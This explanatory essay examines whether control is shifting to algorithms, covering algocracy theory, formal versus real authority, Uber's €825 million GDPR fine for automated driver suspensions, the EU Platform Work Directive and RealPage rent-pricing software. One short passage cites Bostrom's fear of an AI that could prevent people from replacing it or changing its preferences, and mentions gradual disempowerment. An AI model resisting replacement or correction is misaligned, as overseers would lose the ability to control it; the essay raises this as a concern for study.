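# Is control over the economy and over what counts as true already passing from companies and governments to algorithms?

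## What is claimed, and how a transfer of control could be recognised

An algorithm is a procedure that software follows to turn data into an output. It may be a fixed rule that a programmer wrote, such as a formula for late fees, or a model that a developer trained on past examples, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will repay. Companies and governments use both kinds to make or prepare decisions that their staff once made, such as which driver gets the next job, how much rent to charge for a flat, which taxpayer to audit, and which post to put at the top of a page. Delegation means giving a system authority over all or part of a decision, and organisations have delegated to software in this sense for decades.

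Some writers go further and claim that these separate acts of delegation have given algorithms the control that companies and governments had over the economy and over what the public accepts as true, or are now doing so. Some versions of this claim are much stronger than others, and evidence for one version often doesn't support another.

### Claims of different strength

Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, argues that the takeover has already happened. His *Our Skynet Moment*, a book chapter from the late 2010s named after the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, describes the financial market as a world-spanning machine that has humanity in its grip and resists attempts to bring it back under control. O'Reilly writes that traders now compete over microseconds and that programs make more than half of all stock market trades, though he gives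 no source for that figure. He also quotes John Thain, a former head of the New York Stock Exchange, on the complex securities that banks sold before the crash of 2008. Modelling one slice of one such security took about three hours on one of the fastest computers in the United States, and Thain concluded that practically nobody dealing in these securities had understood what they were doing.

O'Reilly's argument is milder than his title. He grants that the machine is "not yet intelligent or autonomous" and that it still depends on people. He objects to its goal, which people chose. In his telling, Western governments aimed for full employment after the Second World War and for low inflation from the 1970s. Economists then argued that firms should serve their shareholders, and in 1981 Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, announced that the company would no longer tolerate units with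 low margins or slow growth. O'Reilly dates the takeover from that announcement, and trading programs play no part in his account of how it began.

The philosopher Gabriele Contessa reaches a similar conclusion about corporations in *The Robot Apocalypse is Already Here*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. Contessa argues that a robot is threatening because it pursues the goals its makers gave it while nobody controls it, and that the same is true of a large corporation. In Contessa's view, a big firm is too complex for its managers to control, so junior employees and, increasingly, algorithms decide most of what it does. Contessa adds that a chief executive who keeps acting against the firm's interests will lose the job to someone who does not. The chief executive answers to a board, which answers to shareholders, many of which are also corporations.

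Very little of this argument concerns software. Contessa offers no data for the statement that AI increasingly controls the daily operations of most large firms, and the rest of the argument would hold for a firm that used no software. If that argument is right, people had only weak control over corporations before algorithms were in use, which is a different claim from saying that control is now passing to algorithms.

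The philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò (2022), in *Welcoming Our Robot Overlords*, found Contessa persuasive up to a point. Táíwò had spent a series of articles comparing candidates for who runs the world (monopolists, strongmen, crime bosses, technocrats) and suspected that rule by corporations was the most plausible. As a rough check, he compared Amazon's market value of about $1.7 trillion with some $130 trillion for a round table of the biggest asset managers and corporations. These figures compare the candidates' size, which cannot establish that any of them rules. Táíwò doubted that any single force does, and thought it likelier that power lies in a shifting mixture of all of them, with luck and circumstance determining which is strongest in a given place.

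A more modest claim is that a transfer has begun. The term for this is "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, which the sociologist A. Aneesh developed from a study of outsourced work. *Global Labor* (2009) concerns people in India who worked online on projects for corporations in the United States. Aneesh wanted to know what kept their work organised without an office hierarchy spanning both countries, and he concluded that it was the programming of the software the work passed through. In his scheme, a bureaucracy governs by legal rules, a market by prices and an algocracy by code.

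John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* brought the term "algocracy" into political philosophy. He defines it as a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and constrain what people in the system can do. He says outright that he means something mundane that already exists, not computers seizing power. His worry is about legitimacy, and he models it on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by the knowledgeable. If public decisions are more legitimate when they produce better results, and algorithms produce better results than officials do, then there is a case for giving algorithms the authority, even where no citizen or official can follow how they reach their outputs. Danaher thinks that authority drifts towards algorithms because they are useful, that resisting this would mean giving up real benefits, and that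 the available ways of living with it are unlikely to work.

However, "structure and constrain" is a weak criterion, because a paper form also constrains the clerk who fills it in. A country could be full of algocratic systems in Danaher's sense while people still made every important decision.

The remaining claims are about the future. Danaher refers readers to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the possibility of an intelligent machine controlling the world. Others expect gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence without any seizure of power. Táíwò quotes Bostrom's fear of an AI that could "prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". No present-day case can confirm or refute such a forecast. But the inability to replace a system, which Bostrom describes, would make any transfer of control last, and it is something to look for today.

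### Software, its owner and the person who signs

One difficulty is that "control is passing to algorithms" can describe several quite different events. Suppose a supermarket chain lets a program order its stock each night. A decision has moved to software, but the directors have given up very little control because they chose the program, set its budget and can switch it off.

Suppose a thousand independent grocers rent their ordering program from one supplier. The supplier can change what all of them sell by changing one rule. Power has moved from the grocers to the supplier, which is a company with owners and directors.

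Or suppose each shop's manager must sign every order, has four minutes to do it, and knows nothing about demand except what the program displays. The manager still formally approves the orders but has lost most of the influence over what the shop buys.

The headline "Algorithms now decide what shops stock" could fairly describe any of these cases, but the grocers might want a competition authority to step in, while the shop manager might want more time. Scholars differ in a similar way. John Danaher observes that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who treats computer code as a kind of regulation, cares mainly about who owns and controls the code. Danaher is concerned with how code makes public decisions harder to follow.

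In the 1990s, economists described the shop manager's position, but with a human subordinate in place of the program. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board but limited control of it, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions send up, approving them without forming a judgement of their own. Real authority depends on information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will do so only if she is informed about the options and disagrees with the proposal.

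Their model makes this exact. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and no higher than 1, measures how closely their interests agree. Finding things out costs her *g*(*E*). When she holds the formal authority, her expected payoff is

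*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and chooses the option she likes best. The middle term covers the cases in which she is uninformed and approves whatever he proposes. Approving is sensible then, and not necessarily lazy, because choosing without information might leave her with something far worse.

Under this formula, the superior will go on informing herself until the extra benefit, (1 − *eα*)·*B*, no longer exceeds the extra cost. Full information is worth half of *B* to her if *eα* is 0.5, but only a twentieth if *eα* is 0.95. So the more capable the subordinate and the closer his aims to hers, the less reason she has to know enough to correct him, which matters a good deal for software. Aghion and Tirole identify other circumstances with the same effect, including overload, urgency and the splitting of oversight among several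 superiors. A program that issues thousands of recommendations a day could easily create both overload and urgency.

The model needs some adjusting to fit a machine, which has no career to advance. Any conflict of aims must come from the target that developers trained the system to hit or from limits that a vendor built into it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026), who works at the Bank for International Settlements and writes in a personal capacity, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. When a firm rents such a system, it delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside company has set, an arrangement Park calls "stacked delegation". The firm can rewrite its instructions to the system but cannot move those limits.

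Park tested this on language models with 20 invented business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. The clearest comparison used Meta's Llama before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to values its developer has chosen. After alignment, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. Park also measures how far a system must move from its usual pattern of recommendations before its advice flips, using a standard distance between probability distributions. A system that favours one option in 90% of runs must move 0.51 units, and one that favours it in 99% must move 1.61, about three times as far. These are scenario experiments, the evidence on the commercial models is indirect, and some of the rigidity is meant to keep the systems safe. Where a firm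 does lose authority in this way, much of that authority has gone to another firm, the model's developer.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation also comes in steps. If a tax office's software ranks returns by how suspicious they look and an inspector chooses whom to audit, the software is advisory. If it drafts the audit notice but an inspector must sign it before it goes out, the office works by approval. If the notice goes out at once and an inspector can withdraw it later, the office relies on after-the-fact review. If notices go out and no inspector judges the individual case, the decision is fully automated. Danaher mentions a working example of automation in Massachusetts, where a face-recognition system was used to revoke driving licences.

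Danaher uses a coarser scale from the debate about military drones, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. His own tax example shows why a finer scale helps. In his "on the loop" version, the system issues summonses automatically and officials then choose whether to carry them out, which blurs approval with later review. The difference matters a lot to the taxpayer, because a file that nobody reads goes no further if officials must approve it, but goes through if they only review it afterwards. In the second case the decision is fully automated, however the office describes it.

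The steps describe procedure, and a human reviewer can lack influence even at the cautious end. Some systems rely on factors that a person can put into words and check. When a system does not, as Danaher points out, a reviewer may be firmly in the loop and still struggle to judge whether the output is right.

### Five questions to put to a case

The distinctions so far boil down to five questions that can be put to any organisation that uses such a system.

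1. Which decision has the organisation delegated, and how much money or how many people does it touch? Sorting the post and cutting off a pension are both delegated decisions.
2. Who sets the goal and the limits? It may be the organisation, its software vendor, a legislature or, conceivably, nobody in particular.
3. What share of the decisions takes effect without human judgement? A signature does not settle this.
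4. What is the override rate, meaning the share of the system's recommendations that people change or reject?
5. Who can take the authority back, and at what cost? This is revocability. A legal right to switch a system off is worth little if the people who could do the work have left.

Control over a decision would have meaningfully passed to an algorithm if the decision were important, no person or body effectively set its goal, hardly anyone judged or corrected individual cases, and nobody could take back control of it without unacceptable consequences. If an identifiable company sets the goal and can readily withdraw the system, that is delegation, possibly with a shift of power towards the company. Most real cases will presumably fall somewhere between the two.

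### A lender with 10,000 applications

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications in a year, each for $10,000, or $100 million in total. Software rejects 6,000 outright. It scores the other 4,000 and sends them with a recommendation to staff, who change the outcome in 80 cases.

The lender can truthfully report either that its staff sign 40% of all decisions or that they alter 2% of the recommendations they see, which is 0.8% of all outcomes. The lender's board sets the goal, which is to keep defaults below a certain level. To take the authority back, the lender would need staff to judge the 6,000 applications that are now rejected automatically. If a careful reading takes half an hour, that would add up to 3,000 working hours a year, which is expensive but possible, at least while the lender still employs people who know how to read an application.

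The 2% is the figure people are most likely to misread. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, *α* is the chance that superior and subordinate would want the same outcome. Staff override a recommendation when they are informed and disagree, so the override rate is *E* × (1 − *α*), and very different offices can have the same rate. In one office, staff study all 4,000 files, disagree with 2% of them, and change 80. In another, staff really study only 160 files, disagree with half of those, and accept the recommendations on the rest, so they also change 80. The annual report would look the same for both lenders, although people have judged 40% of all applications at the first and 1.6% at the second.

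A low override rate can therefore mean that the tool is good or that staff aren't checking its recommendations. To find out which, the lender could slip 100 files with recommendations it knows are wrong into the ordinary workload. An informed reader should disagree with every one of those recommendations, so the share of files that staff send back estimates *E*. The attentive office would return nearly all of them and the other office about four. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as the software's real ones, and staff who knew about the exercise would no doubt read more carefully that week.

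A companion test is to have staff decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation, which shows how often they would disagree with it on their own. If they disagree on half the files in that test but change only 2% when they can see the recommendation, they are deferring to the software. Only the repayment records can show whether they are right to defer. A tool can be good even if its reviewers approve whatever it recommends, and the formula suggests that a good tool tends to make reviewers do so.

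Neither test covers the 6,000 people whom the software turned away. No staff member saw their files, so none could override the decision, and the lender cannot find out whether they would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them at random. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior may build a reputation for staying out of small matters and stepping in on large ones, so 80 overrides on the lender's biggest loans would mean something different from 80 corrections of trivial errors. All of these tests follow from a theoretical model that Aghion and Tirole built for human hierarchies and did not check against data.

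There is also no ready-made measure to use in their place. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Cristian Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and work design, chosen from 6,096 records. Only 14 dealt with how firms divide decision rights between people and AI systems, and none supplied a validated firm-level measure of that division. Existing scales measure how much autonomy workers feel they have or how much a firm has technically automated, but not who makes the decisions.

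The finding needs some caution. It comes from a working paper by a single author, who proposes his own 36-item index to fill the gap, and that index has not yet been tested in the field. The search also covered only one database and leaned towards research on manufacturing and "human-centric" workplaces, so it could have missed a measure from banking supervision or public administration. But as far as Espinal Maya could find, regulators have no accepted scale for measuring how much authority a company has handed to software.

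## Work: Uber's automatic suspension of drivers

Uber's app connects passengers with drivers, whom the company generally treats as self-employed. The app offers drivers trips, sets their pay for each trip and records their performance, which is much of what a shift manager would do at a taxi firm. Using software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers is called algorithmic management.

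In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for letting software switch off drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Outsiders can rarely find out whether anyone at a company reviews individual cases before a decision takes effect. The authority had the power to investigate this, and it concluded that nobody at Uber had reviewed the drivers' cases first.

### From a flag to a lost income

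Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how passengers rated them. Either record could cost a driver the account.

The first route began with suspected fraud. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision, Sterling gives two examples of what triggered a flag: taking a detour that seemed meant only to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The system then temporarily deactivated the flagged driver's account.

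On the second route, low ratings also led to automatic temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 summary of the case. Drivers deactivated by either route could no longer accept rides, so their income from Uber stopped at once.

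Suppose a driver takes a detour around a closed bridge on a Friday evening. Uber's software detects that the route is longer than expected and suspends the account. On Monday an employee reviews the file and restores the account, but the driver has lost a weekend's earnings. The suspension was still fully automated because the review came afterwards.

Ratings are a little different because they are judgements made by people. But a passenger who gives two stars is judging one ride. She presumably doesn't know the driver's average or how close it is to the cut-off, and she isn't asked whether the driver should lose the account.

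### How 171 drivers brought the case

Brahim Ben Ali, from the outskirts of Lille, drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, he recalls working up to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour and wondering why other drivers earned more. He asked Uber for all the data it held on him and got refusals or partial answers. In 2019 he and his union organised protests across France, and Uber then disconnected him without explanation.

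Ben Ali believed that an algorithm had made this decision, but a manager annoyed by the protests could also have made it, and a driver cannot tell which from a blocked account. To find out, he turned to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, and to PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers get their data. Its founder, the mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye, pressed Uber for months and eventually went to its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The records drivers obtained showed how long they had waited for a ride, where they were before accepting it and how many offers they turned down.

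The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, then filed a collective complaint for 171 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint's arrival to 2020, with additions in 2021, while PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) dates it to 2019. EU rules made the Dutch authority responsible for the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The CNIL worked with the Dutch authority throughout.

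The complaint also concerned what Uber told drivers about their data and where it sent that data. The Dutch authority dealt with those parts first, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. It decided on the deactivations on 17 August 2026 and announced the fine four days later. By then, any driver the software had cut off in 2018 had waited about eight years.

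### What "solely automated" means

The authority relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

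PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the GDPR forbids neither scoring drivers nor deactivating them. Uber got into trouble because a score led to a deactivation without any human involvement in between. The effect on drivers was easily shown to be significant. Stanciuc's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) explains that the Dutch regulator treated a suspension as more than a change in account status because a driver without an account cannot work.

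The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to interpret. If one employee clicking "confirm" were enough to make a decision human, any company could avoid the article by hiring a few clerks. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this problem in April 2023, in an earlier case brought by drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that software only raised the first signal and that a Risk team in Kraków then investigated every case by hand.

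The court didn't accept this. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, reports that Uber failed to show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not heard the drivers or had any personal contact with them. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whose cases the team had settled by talking to them after a temporary block.

The appeal court treated the decisions as solely automated even though people had handled the files, as Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers' side, explains in a Fountain Court note (2023). A lower court had accepted Uber's account of its human reviewers. The appeal court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

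A decision can therefore be solely automated because no person took part in it, or because the person who did contributed nothing. In the 2026 case, the Dutch authority found that no person took part. The CNIL describes this finding as a "complete absence of human intervention" in the temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both kinds of deactivation for low ratings. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being", in a statement that *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes in full. "First" means that a review after the account has been deactivated is not enough.

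The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. This is partly a separate offence, but it also bears on control, because a driver who doesn't know that software made the decision, or what it reacted to, can't easily explain what happened.

Proving that a reviewer rubber-stamped the algorithm's decisions will be harder than proving that there was no reviewer. In March 2025 the Dutch authority consulted on draft guidance that would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case calls for it. An inspector can only establish whether a case called for overruling the algorithm by finding out how often the software was wrong. In 2023 the judges looked for cases that a conversation with the driver had settled, which is close to asking for an override rate.

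### Uber's defence

Uber says it strongly disagrees with the decision and considers the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling, the company makes the following points:

- It never automated permanent deactivations, whether for fraud or for low ratings.
- Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.
- Its policies provide for human review, and drivers can dispute a suspension.
- Few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low customer ratings.

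The first point contradicts the authority, which says that software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. An appeal court may have to settle which is right. Uber has some reason to be careful about claiming human review, because the Amsterdam judges found little to support its description of the Kraków team. But that case concerned alleged fraud, so it doesn't establish how Uber handled drivers with low ratings.

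The two sides disagree less about temporary suspensions than they seem to. Software could have imposed a suspension alone even if it was short and the driver could dispute it. A two-week block is much worse for a driver than a two-hour one, so the length of these suspensions matters to how serious the violation was, but much less to whether there was one.

The figure of 126 is small. Five years at that rate would come to 630 people, in a business that involves around 240,000 European drivers, according to one current lawsuit. But the figure covers only one year and only low ratings. It excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which may well have been far more common. The authority has not published a count of the drivers affected, so there is no public figure for the share of all deactivations that took effect without human judgement.

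European privacy regulators may fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, which puts the maximum at roughly €1.78 billion, according to PPC Land. The fine is 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum, and is the second-largest that any regulator has issued under the GDPR.

Uber has appealed, but no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. Newman (2026) expects that the appeals could take several years. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. Such challenges often succeed at least in part. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

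The Board's summary also states that Uber has stopped the violations. Two of the five questions, those about goals and revocability, have fairly clear answers here. Uber decided what its software should look for and what should happen to drivers it flagged, and could change the practice when it wanted to. The software held real power over individual drivers for a while, but Uber never lost control of it. If the authority is right about the facts, Uber used automation to exercise its power over workers more cheaply and with less chance of anyone listening to them.

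### Pay and the allocation of rides

Deactivation is the rarest decision Uber's software makes about drivers. The software most often decides which driver gets a ride and how much the ride pays, and drivers are now challenging those decisions too.

Worker Info Exchange International, an organisation led by the former British Uber driver James Farrar, has brought a collective action in the Netherlands on behalf of the roughly 240,000 drivers. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting the fee for each ride and choosing its driver without human involvement, and that none of the exceptions applies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations in this case, but the Amsterdam judgments of 2023 lend them some support, since they also treated the automated assignment of rides and calculation of prices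 as automated decisions.

Ben Ali and Dehaye are preparing a separate action with about 19,000 drivers. Ben Ali estimates that each driver could claim around €40,000. The total would be about €760 million, nearly as much as the fine.

Several drivers suspect that turning down offers leads to fewer or worse ones. Cem Kurun, who drives in Zurich, told Swissinfo that he often waits in the same place as other drivers and watches them get ride after ride. Uber says it is "completely false" that it adjusts prices or offers to a driver's individual behaviour, such as earlier refusals. Kurun's experience fits his suspicion, but chance or a distance rule he can't see could also explain it. Uber's denial concerns what the software takes into account and leaves open whether any person is involved in setting fares or choosing drivers.

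It is hard to see how an employee could approve every match between a driver and a passenger, because passengers expect a car within minutes and the delay would make the service useless. If the courts decide that Article 22 covers these decisions, the argument will probably be about the contract exception, and whether full automation is necessary for a contract to drive people around. Under that exception, drivers could ask a person to review a fare or a pattern of offers afterwards. That would give them some protection against errors, although the software would still make nearly every decision before anyone reviewed it.

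### How common algorithmic management is

Uber is an extreme case because its drivers deal with an app for almost everything. Most workers have a boss they can talk to, but many of those bosses use similar software.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers at firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic tools used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*). About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Managers often thought the tools had improved their decisions, but they also worried, among other things, that it was unclear who was accountable and that they could not easily follow a tool's logic.

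The survey is good evidence that managers widely rely on software, but much weaker evidence that they have stopped making decisions. It counts any software that fully or partially automates a manager's task, so a program that suggests next week's rota counts as much as one that sends it out. A firm with only one such tool is included in the 90%. The managers were also describing their own work, and a manager who approves whatever the software recommends may believe that it has improved her judgement.

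Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites newer figures from workers. In a Eurofound report from November 2026, more than 40% of platform workers described invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and "gamification", the use of game-like rewards to steer their behaviour. This group is much narrower than the OECD's, and the answers describe how the work feels, so they can't establish who or what made a particular decision.

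Software can also direct people without deciding anything in the legal sense. Some gig workers interviewed by Human Rights Watch said that bonuses, ratings and similar pressures had pushed them into accepting orders for unsafe work (*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, 2026). Because a courier who accepts such an order has formally chosen it, Article 22, which is about decisions, is of limited help against this kind of pressure.

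### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps. Its central rule, in Article 10, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Human Rights Watch sum this up as a ban on firing by algorithm, but the rule would also cover the brief fraud suspensions that Uber defends, as well as the permanent removals it denies having automated. It protects the self-employed too, and has no exception for contracts or consent.

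After a significant decision, workers can also demand an explanation and ask the platform to reconsider, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the training and authority to override their decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. Reviewers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to overrule the software often, a problem that Article 22 leaves to the courts.

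The directive also bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state, monitoring their private conversations or predicting whether they will join a union. Platforms must explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate people, and consult workers' representatives before substantially changing those systems. The directive creates a presumption that workers are employees if the platform directs and controls what they do. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that automated monitoring and decision-making can count as evidence of such control, regardless of the contract's terms.

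An EU directive generally needs national laws to take full effect. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them, and four of the EU's 27 members did. In late October, a law firm's briefing, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), listed no country that had fully implemented the directive. By late November, Human Rights Watch counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and Lithuania joined them by the deadline.

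Among the rest, about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status. Poland's draft went beyond the EU minimum in several respects. But eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, and France's labour minister had admitted that his country would be late.

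According to Europinione, Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver that the delays were not especially surprising, particularly in countries with recent or upcoming elections. She was more concerned about Czechia, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the directive to weaken labour law in other sectors. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay over a separate directive on whistle-blowers.

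Until the national laws take effect, most platform workers will have to rely mainly on Article 22, which may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The proposed text would let a company decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision. PPC Land argues that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that wording. If the proposal passes, the directive's separate rule on suspending accounts would matter much more, at least in the countries that have adopted it.

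## Prices: RealPage and the setting of rents by software

RealPage, a firm in Richardson, Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords who are supposed to compete for tenants. It is the largest American provider of such software for ordinary apartment buildings. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used the software to price about a third of all one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

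The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, accusing it of helping landlords keep rents high. RealPage settled without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so the most detailed public description of its software comes from the government's side of the case.

### From private records to a daily rent

Two of RealPage's products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), drew on confidential records from competing landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, lists rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy projections. The software collected these from the programs landlords use to track payments and leases, including some programs that RealPage sells. A third product, Lease Rent Options, relied on data each landlord typed in.

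AIRM uses three forecasting models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit at a given property. The other two predict whether a tenant will renew an expiring lease, one before the landlord has approved a renewal rent and one after. The software compares expected demand with the number of units the landlord wants to let. Suppose six leases in a building are about to end and the models predict that four tenants will renew, leaving two units to fill. If five people are likely to apply at the current rent, the software can recommend a higher one.

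RealPage also wrote rules, called guardrails, that could override this calculation. The software derived a price floor and a price ceiling from the rents of a property's competitors. According to the government's complaint, the software never recommended a rent below the floor but sometimes recommended one above the ceiling. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan (all the flats of one layout) had reached its target occupancy. People at RealPage designed these rules, rather than having a model learn them from data, and the Justice Department argues that the rules tended to push rents above the competitive level.

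Each day, a property manager received a recommended rent for each floor plan and could accept or override it. According to the 2024 complaint, accepting was easier. A manager who wanted a different rent had to give a business reason, and a RealPage pricing adviser could dispute it and take the matter to the manager's superiors. Landlords could also turn on "auto-accept", which put recommended rents into effect without anyone approving them that day.

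### How often landlords accepted the recommendation

The acceptance rate, the share of recommended rents that landlords did not override, is the closest thing in this case to a measure of how much authority they had delegated. No independent party seems to have published one.

The highest estimates of how often landlords accept RealPage's recommended rents come from the company's critics. In a 2022 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, former RealPage employees estimated from memory that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. Dozens of tenants sued after the investigation was published, and their lawyers alleged in a class action that landlords accepted 80% to 90%. RealPage, which has an obvious interest in a low number, replied in a 2024 statement that its customers were free to refuse recommendations, that it never punished them for refusing, and that they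 accepted recommendations at widely varying rates far below those alleged.

Even an agreed acceptance rate would need careful interpretation because, as with the lender, it can combine recommendations that a person reviewed with those accepted automatically. If auto-accept handles 70 of a landlord's 100 floor plans and a manager changes the recommended rent on 10 of the other 30, the acceptance rate is 90%, even though she rejected a third of the recommendations she reviewed.

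A low acceptance rate could also mislead, by understating the software's influence. If the software recommends $2,000 and the manager charges $1,985, she has overridden it, but the software still largely determined the rent. More informative measures would be how far final rents were from the recommendations and how far they were from the rents managers would have chosen without them. The second measure requires an experiment like the one described earlier for the lender, with managers pricing a random sample of flats without the software.

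### The effect on rents

Prosecutors said that one landlord told RealPage it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. This is one customer's view of what the software did for it, and it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software rather than from other changes in the local market.

For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), the economists Calder-Wang and Kim collected by hand the dates on which management companies adopted pricing software and combined them with each building's rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019. Managers who used the software responded more to the market. In booms they charged higher rents and left more flats empty than managers of comparable buildings without it, and in downturns they charged less and filled more flats.

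This pattern could simply mean that the software sets rents well, so the authors also tested for coordination. They estimated how readily renters move to another building when their rent rises. From this they calculated what landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Actual rents fitted the joint-profit calculation better, and the authors estimated the resulting mark-up at about $25 per unit per month. The test is indirect because it depends on modelling renters' choices correctly, and landlords didn't adopt the software at random.

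The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, used a similar kind of model and reached a higher estimate, that coordination through pricing algorithms cost renters in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The estimate adds little to the evidence that landlords coordinate, because the council largely assumed coordination and calculated what it cost renters.

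RealPage denies that its software harmed renters. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman told ProPublica that the company believed the data had helped lower rents, reduce vacancies and strengthen competition. Calder-Wang and Kim's results for downturns give this some support. The company's other main defence is that landlords remain free to decide, and Newsday also reports that they do not have to follow the suggestions. But a recommendation based on rivals' confidential records can weaken competition even if a manager is free to reject it, considers it carefully and accepts it for good commercial reasons.

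### The Justice Department's case

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and they can make such an agreement without meeting. The Justice Department argued first that landlords had agreed, through their separate contracts with RealPage, to pool sensitive information that each would normally hide from the others. It also argued that adopting software designed to align prices amounted to an agreement to align them. Its third claim, against RealPage alone, was that the company had monopolised the market for such software, since rivals couldn't match its data without signing similar contracts.

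The department proposed a settlement in November 2025. The main terms are as follows:

- When the software calculates a rent, it may use the landlord's own private data and public data, but generally not private data from competing properties.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, or reward them for accepting one.
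- Each landlord must choose its own settings for auto-accept.
- If the software lets rents rise above the ceiling by some percentage, it must let them fall below the floor by the same percentage, and the landlord must set that percentage.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by 18 months, and the department can inspect the software's code.

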